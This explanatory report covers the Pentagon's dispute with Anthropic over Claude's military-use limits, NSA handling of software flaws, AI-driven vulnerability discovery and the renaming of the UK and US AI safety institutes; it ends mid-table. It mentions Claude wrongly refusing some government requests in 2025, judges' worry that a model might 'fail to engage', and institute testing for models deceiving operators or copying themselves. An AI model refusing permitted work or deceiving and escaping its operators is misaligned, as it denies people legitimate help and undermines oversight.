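Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also required every Pentagon AI contract to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. By March the government had formally labelled the company a risk to national security. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI largely over safety, had worked closely with the American military, so the dispute is the clearest test yet of whether a safety-minded company can set its own terms for such work.

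### From bans to contracts

Other AI companies had already dropped limits of their own. OpenAI's usage policy ruled out "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words. That December it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American security agencies and their contractors. Google reversed its position on weapons three months later. All of these limits were company policies, so the companies could change them whenever they liked.

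Anthropic also took on military work but kept some restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for ordinary customers. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also includes weapons development among the permitted uses.

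Anthropic's terms for military users had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials knew this when they granted the clearance and signed the agreement, and the court found no sign that they considered it a security risk. Anthropic worked with the military under those terms for about two years.

### The ultimatum

In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", according to a court petition from Anthropic summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its limits on military use except the two exclusions. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was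 not written to address".

The Maduro raid in January worsened the dispute. An Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's part in an operation that press reports identified as the raid. Michael took the question as a challenge to the military's judgement, although Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's reliability.

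On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the military needs a product the first treats as too dangerous to use.

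Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that night.

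Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. They relied on a memo in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a separate court, and did so on 9 March.

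| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
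| Final ruling | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

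Both courts had to consider whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the military was using. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But the evidence in Lin's court was that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, change a model after delivery or switch it off. The government eventually abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a review by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

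Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied on the fact that before delivery, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that tendency wherever it runs. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that the Pentagon could reasonably worry a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Refusals had caused trouble in 2025, when Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

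The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new Claude model before approving it, but testing can't eliminate this risk. If a model wrongly refused one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would miss the fault about 90% of the time. But the same is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

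Katsas also held that "manipulate" doesn't imply a bad motive. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but he thought the law covers what a supplier does, whatever the motive. This reading could apply to almost every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for restrictions it had openly disclosed.

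The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk, and Hegseth had publicly accused it of "arrogance". Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

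Hegseth's ultimatum partly supports Katsas, because it made the designation depend on that term two days before Amodei publicly refused. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to cancel its Claude subscription, as Hegseth demanded in his announcement. Lin found that the law gave him no power to demand this. On the evidence, the Pentagon had a real disagreement with a supplier and then punished it far more widely than the disagreement required.

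### The position in late 2026

The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's permanent injunction also remains in force and blocks the wider measures, so civilian agencies can use Claude and defence contractors can use it for other work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

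It took the Pentagon months to replace Claude. American forces used it in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and officials did not expect to finish moving their classified AI work to other suppliers until October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, according to news reports in the court record.

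On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's terms prohibit weapons development, but according to RedState's account of the D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic had allowed that use.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed this. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company with so many civilian customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon, whereas one that earned most of its money from defence would probably have signed.

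### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI accepted military use of its technology for "all lawful purposes" but says its contracts contain limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three, from principles OpenAI published in July: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions.

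Two of these resemble the limits that Anthropic lost its contract over. They differ mainly in how much they depend on existing rules. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in February barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, that limit would weaken, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. That is a stronger promise, though the meaning of "intentional" could be disputed, and outsiders haven't seen the whole contract.

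In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, and OpenAI did keep some practical control over its models, saying it would provide them only through the cloud and run its own safety filters. On Katsas's reading of "manipulate", that control might make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too. The Pentagon was willing to accept this arrangement, which suggests that officials objected less to limits as such than to limits they couldn't interpret or change themselves.

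Less is public about the other suppliers. xAI reportedly agreed in February to allow all lawful uses. The eight companies whose classified deals the Pentagon announced in May presumably did too, since Hegseth's strategy required every contract to include a clause allowing all lawful uses.

### Should a supplier decide how a democracy fights?

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, says a company can decline military business but can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit appeal. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the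 opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

Michael's best evidence that Anthropic had a veto is a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael had good reason to reject that arrangement, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's answer. But the record contains no example of Anthropic stopping an operation, and the company had no technical means of enforcing its contract. The Pentagon could also end any power Anthropic had over it by buying from someone else, as it soon did.

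The appeal to democracy is strong against an unelected chief executive, but it doesn't settle what the Pentagon should be allowed to do. Voters elect Congress too, and Congress had passed no law on either of the disputed uses of AI. In practice, "lawful" often means whatever the Pentagon's own lawyers consider lawful. The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have had little effect on it at first, though the Pentagon might not want to bind itself in a future war.

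Anthropic's claim that the law lags behind the technology is well supported on surveillance, as the agencies' warrantless data purchases show. The claim also has merit on weapons. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

But a gap in the law doesn't show that a company should fill it. Anthropic has a better claim to set limits where it knows more than its customer. Amodei has said that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be vital to national defence, but that today's models aren't reliable enough. This is much like an aircraft maker stating the speed above which a wing may fail. The surveillance limit is harder to defend this way, because Claude might be very good at surveillance, and the limit rests mostly on a view about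 what governments should do to their citizens. A company may refuse to help on those grounds, but its engineers have no special authority on the question.

Critics of both sides object, with good reason, that people's rights shouldn't depend on a contract between a company and an army. Someone under surveillance is not a party to the contract and will probably never see it. Anthropic couldn't check whether the military was keeping its promises, and the company's surveillance limit protected only Americans. When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon changed suppliers. A law would apply to every supplier, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Anthropic's refusal did at least bring the disagreement into the open.

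Another criticism is that Anthropic helped to create the military's dependence on AI. Amodei's entente strategy called for military superiority through AI, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that his company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. It is awkward to tell officials they need a technology to defend the country and then withhold part of it. Still, the Pentagon had wanted AI for years before Anthropic existed, and it replaced Claude within about eight months. Anthropic probably did more to speed up the military's adoption of language models than to cause it.

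Anthropic's opponents also used its warnings about AI against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that AFPI's brief against a rehearing cites the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Amodei had made much the same point in arguing against giving Claude control of weapons. The judges treated it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, though it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

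## Do security agencies put attack ahead of defence?

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for hacking while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply-chain risk, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. The NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence. It also protects the government's classified networks and advises companies on security. Both attack and defence involve looking for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use.

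Attack and defence conflict because foreign armies and American hospitals run much of the same software. If the NSA finds a flaw in Windows and tells Microsoft, the repair protects everyone, including the people the agency wants to spy on. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it can keep using it, but any criminal or foreign spy who finds the flaw can use it too. Officials call the choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it for the government's own operations an equities decision.

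How the NSA has handled the conflict between attack and defence matters to anyone who wants security agencies to make AI safer, especially now that the agency decides which models fall under the government's secret review. Its record on encryption goes back to the 1970s.

### A shorter key and stronger tables

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, asked for a cipher that banks and other businesses could use. IBM offered one, the NSA evaluated it, and it became a federal standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. An attacker can read a DES message by trying every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That made the search 256 times easier than with a 64-bit key.

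Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try all the keys in about a day. Few organisations other than large governments could have afforded one. By 1998 the EFF had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

The NSA also helped to make DES stronger, though outsiders learned this only much later. The cipher scrambles data with eight tables of numbers, and because its designers wouldn't explain how they had chosen them, many people suspected a deliberate weakness. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of analysing ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Even small changes to the tables could have made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, said in 1994 that his team had known about the method in 1974 and had built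 the tables to resist it. The NSA had asked them to keep this secret. Accounts differ on how much of the work on the tables was the NSA's own, but the agency supported giving the public a defence against an attack that wasn't yet publicly known.

The NSA wanted DES to be a cipher with no shortcuts, but with a key short enough for someone with enormous computing power to guess. American officials later called this approach "nobody but us". The advantage it gives doesn't last, as the falling price of a DES-cracking machine showed.

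In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to get a similar advantage openly. It proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The chip's 80-bit key had about 16 million times as many possible values as a DES key. But two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people wanted to buy a telephone that the government could listen to, and the plan had failed by 1996. Because officials had disclosed the chip's purpose, customers, engineers and foreign buyers could reject it.

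### The random numbers in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and even a good cipher won't protect the data if a spy can predict those numbers. In 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a special rule. The point sQ is the sum of s copies of Q. A computer can quickly calculate sQ from s and Q, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from Q and sQ.

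The generator keeps a secret number, s. In a slightly simplified version, each round does two things:

- It outputs R = sQ.
- It replaces the secret with a new one calculated from sP.

Suppose someone knows a number d that links the two constants, so that P = dQ. Then

sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ) = dR.

Someone who knows d can see R, because it is the output, and can multiply it by d to get the generator's next secret and then predict all later output. The real generator hides a small part of each result, so that person has to test some extra candidates, but a computer can do this quickly. Someone who doesn't know d would have to solve the backwards problem, which is thought to be impossible in practice. But whoever picked the constants could have chosen d first and used it to calculate one point from the other.

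NIST published P and Q in its standard without explaining how Q was chosen. At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that a number like d could exist and that anyone who knew it could predict the output. They didn't accuse the NSA of having it. Dual_EC_DRBG was far slower than the alternatives and its output was slightly biased, so many cryptographers assumed hardly anyone would use it.

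They were wrong, because the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software toolkit in 2004, before NIST had approved it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

By then documents from Edward Snowden had described an NSA programme to influence commercial encryption standards, and *The New York Times* had linked the documents to this generator. NIST advised people to stop using it in September 2013 and removed it from the revised standard. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, later called the agency's failure to drop its support after 2007 "regrettable". Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knew d. But the agency never proved that it had chosen Q innocently, which it could easily have done by choosing Q with a method that others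 could repeat.

Another group seems to have exploited the same design. In December 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers then discovered that someone had replaced the constant Q in Juniper's version of the generator in 2012. "Nobody but us" access had depended on that constant, so whoever replaced it could probably have read traffic that customers thought was private. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had linked the change to Chinese government hackers.

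### EternalBlue and the secrets that leak

An agency can also keep secret a vulnerability it finds by chance. The NSA used an attack tool called EternalBlue to exploit one in Windows for more than five years, according to *The Washington Post*. One former employee told the newspaper that using it was like "fishing with dynamite". After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue in April.

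On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, to spread through more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Russian military hackers used the same tool the next month in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage.

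Victims could have installed Microsoft's patch during the two months before WannaCry, so the NSA wasn't the only one at fault. Some would probably have neglected an earlier patch too. But the agency had kept a dangerous flaw secret for years and then failed to stop it from leaking.

The American government decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reports that the National Security Council oversees the process and the NSA provides the secretariat. Ten departments and agencies, including Treasury, Commerce, the CIA and the Pentagon, consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful the flaw is for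 spying. They vote if they can't agree. Agreements with foreign partners or companies that sell vulnerabilities can keep some flaws out of the process.

Published figures give only a partial answer. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its own review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. The percentage also doesn't show how many it kept. If it had reviewed 500 in a year, it would have kept up to 45. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, according to the first public figures under a law that requires annual reports to Congress. Those figures don't include how many it kept either.

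Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, thought outsiders overestimated how many secret flaws the NSA had stockpiled. Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016) describes a hacker conference where most of his audience guessed hundreds and nobody guessed dozens. Healey concluded that it was dozens. The smaller number is reassuring, but even one flaw can do serious harm, as EternalBlue did.

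Governments can also create risks by requiring companies to give police access to their networks. A 1994 law makes American phone companies build networks that investigators can wiretap with a court order. In 2024 officials confirmed that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of those companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. China could use this to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. The hackers also obtained the calls and messages of some people in politics and government.

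Investigators later found that the group mostly used flaws that companies could already have fixed, so the wiretap law didn't by itself let them in. But the law had put very valuable information in one place. That December, American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, the kind of protection the FBI had often complained about.

The NSA's best recent evidence that it doesn't always put attack first is a case from January 2020, in which it told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates. The flaw could have let an attacker disguise malicious software as a trusted company's product, which would have been very useful for spying. The NSA gave up that advantage and, unusually, let Microsoft credit the agency in public.

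The NSA does not always choose attack. It helped to protect DES, and it disclosed most of the flaws it reviewed, if its own figure is right. But it gave up security when that promised it lasting access, and the damage from Dual_EC_DRBG and EternalBlue fell largely on people who had no say in its decisions. More of its resources also go to attack. Intelligence officials told Reuters in 2017 that about 90% of federal spending on cyber programmes went to offensive work, including eavesdropping.

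### When AI finds vulnerabilities in bulk

The equities process rested on the assumption that vulnerabilities were rare and took skilled people a long time to find. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first previously unknown vulnerability found by an AI model to 2024. Reported finds stayed in single or double digits for most of 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 such vulnerabilities.

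Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. Anthropic gave selected companies early access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that the project had found more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by the end of July. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* cites 100,000 vulnerabilities found worldwide in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The two counts can't cover the same thing, and Glasswing's probably includes many flaws that nobody has published or repaired yet.

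Repairs of software bugs have lagged behind discoveries. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recorded Microsoft meeting in May at which a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. In April alone, Anthropic's Mythos model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. Microsoft released patches for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

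If one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too, which makes any single secret flaw less valuable. In 2017 RAND researchers studied about 200 secret vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of staying secret for five years, roughly as long as the NSA used EternalBlue. At a hypothetical rate of 50% a year, the chance would be about 3%. The real rate does seem to be rising. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

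Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, has reacted by giving those companies less time to fix them. It will cut its usual 90 days to 60 in February and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is making a similar change and, according to ITPro, says it sees "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve. Critics include Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, who expects software maintainers to burn out.

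A government has a strong reason to disclose a flaw when others become more likely to find it too. A flaw that China will find in a few months is of little use to the NSA and could do a lot of damage at home. AI also makes it easier for the agency to find a replacement.

But agencies also have an incentive to exploit flaws rather than disclose them. An agency that gets the best model first can, for a few months, find flaws that its rivals can't. It might want to use as many as possible before its rivals catch up, which is when defenders most need to hear about them. Many targets will also be slow to install fixes, so an agency can often keep using a flaw after the software's maker has fixed it. That should mean spies have less to lose by disclosing flaws, but it leaves ordinary users exposed.

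The sheer number of flaws could overwhelm the equities process. Spending half an hour on each of 10,000 flaws would take its members 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the expected surge in vulnerabilities demands changes to the process. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and publicly defended the process in 2014. The paper also notes that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some early flaws because they were so dangerous, which shows that attackers don't always want to keep every flaw secret.

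It would be sensible to automatically disclose flaws found in bulk unless an agency can justify keeping one secret for a short, fixed period. Reviewers could then spend their time on these exceptions. Congress could also require the government to publish how many flaws it has kept secret, since an enemy couldn't identify them from the number alone.

### What the NSA does with Mythos

The *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations and that the company had sent about half a dozen engineers to help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the NSA's supply of the model was exempt from the Pentagon's ban. One person close to the arrangement thought Mythos would be useful for breaking into networks in China and Iran. It isn't clear whether the engineers or the model have been involved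 in live operations. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* says the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report and Anthropic didn't comment.

Another source told the newspaper that the United States had to develop offensive capabilities to strengthen its defences, since its adversaries might build similar tools. Mediafax's *Modelul AI care îngrijorează guvernele ajunge în mâinile serviciilor SUA* repeats this argument. The argument is partly right, because defenders need to know what an attacker's model can do. But they can learn that by testing Mythos on their own systems, and they can then repair the flaws it finds, since keeping those flaws secret would teach them nothing more.

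A US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems during a government exercise (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). In August the NSA also warned the public about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. There is public evidence of both attack and defence, but there are no public figures on how the NSA divides its time with Mythos between them.

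### Who decides under GOLD EAGLE?

President Trump's June order on frontier models also created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Treasury hosts it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Pentagon and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, support it.

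If a bank's engineer uses an AI model and finds a flaw in a free software library, she can send it to GOLD EAGLE, which checks whether it is real and whether someone else has already reported it. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw that meets the requirements becomes a case in VINCE, the platform CISA uses to coordinate disclosure. Specialists at Carnegie Mellon University can then work with the library's maintainers on a repair and a date for publishing the details. The bank doesn't have to report the flaw, and nobody can make the maintainers repair it.

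The 2017 equities charter doesn't cover flaws that outside researchers report so that they can be disclosed quickly, so the government shouldn't be deciding whether to keep the engineer's discovery secret. But the order tells the clearinghouse to look for vulnerabilities itself, and those that government employees find would normally be subject to such a decision.

The NSA's part is less clear. Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the order, which directs Treasury to form the clearinghouse with several officials, including the NSA's director. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) quotes Hegseth promising to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities", but doesn't mention the NSA or say who decides what to disclose. At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run GOLD EAGLE day to day or how it would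 protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

If NSA hackers can read incoming reports, they could use a flaw against a foreign target in the days or weeks before the software's maker fixes it, and the government could still truthfully say that it had disclosed everything. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But a company that worries about it can report flaws only to the software's maker, which would make the clearinghouse less useful.

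Several experts doubt that GOLD EAGLE will help much. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, says that Treasury lacks the trust CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team have built with researchers, and she thinks the team has too few analysts for a programme this size. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury didn't specifically request money for the clearinghouse for 2027. Yet according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, a CISA official said in October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases.

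Moussouris also warns that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers. The thefts of the NSA's tools and of the wiretap records make this a serious concern. The risk would be smaller if GOLD EAGLE deleted technical details soon after passing them on and civilian staff controlled who could read them.

Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, sees a more limited role for the government, which is to tell people about important flaws and what to do about them. The government knows more than most companies about which systems foreign spies are trying to enter. The NSA could share that knowledge without having access to every report.

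The same conflict could arise over flaws in AI models. An agency that discovers how to bypass a Chinese model's safeguards might want to keep the method secret and use it for spying. But researchers showed in 2023 that some such methods work on several companies' models, so secrecy could leave American users exposed too. The equities charter dates from 2017 and was written for ordinary software and hardware. Before agencies test many more frontier models in secret, the government should say whether they must report such flaws to the developers, and how soon.

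## What became of the AI safety institutes?

Britain and the United States each set up a civilian institute to test AI models before the NSA's director had any say over which models count as dangerous. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In 2025 both dropped "safety" from the name. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Each government published one remit before the change and another after it, so we can compare them.

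### The remits before and after

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the UK government's plan. The institute would test models for abilities that help people do harm, such as hacking or making weapons, and for effects on society, including biased answers, discrimination and loss of privacy. It would also test how well safeguards worked and whether people could lose control of a model, for example because it deceived its operators or copied itself. The institute would not regulate AI or declare any model safe.

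National security was part of the institute's plan from the beginning. Ministers argued that some tests required such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them. The institute's first advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. So Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was partly right to say in 2025 that its focus had been on security from the start. But the 2023 plan also covered biased and uncontrolled models, which can do harm without any attacker.

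Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It was also to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with no longer focusing on bias.

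The institute had not planned to test for freedom of speech, so dropping the subject changed little. Vice-President Vance criticised European limits on free speech at the same conference that day, and Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's tone with the Trump administration's. Kyle may have been thinking of the US government, but he didn't say so.

President Biden directed NIST, the US standards agency, to set up the American institute. The institute's 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, and started from the principle, in the US Department of Commerce's words, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". In November 2024 the institute began leading a task force on national-security testing that included the Pentagon and the NSA.

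On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he gave the centre mostly national-security work. It would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", though Lutnick did not mention loss of control. It would also look for back doors in rival countries' models, coordinate with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

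Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought in the institute's outside research partners and had asked those partners to help reduce "ideological bias".

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original subjects | Misuse, effects on society, safeguards, loss of control | National security, public safety, individual rights |
| Dropped in 2025 | Bias | Public safety and individual rights as stated aims |
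| Added in 2025 | Criminal misuse | Rival countries' models, opposition to foreign regulation |
| Staff | About 24 researchers in early 2024, later more than 100 technical staff | No figure in the 2025 announcement |
| Money | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Parent body | Technology department, then the Cabinet Office from July 2026 | NIST |

The British figures for money and current staff come from the AI Security Institute. Its budget is roughly eight times what Congress allowed for the American institute in 2024, which partly explains why it publishes so much more. Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, was its interim director for a time. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI.

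### What the British institute publishes

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 posts from February 2024 to October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it. Sorting them by title and summary gives these rough counts.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
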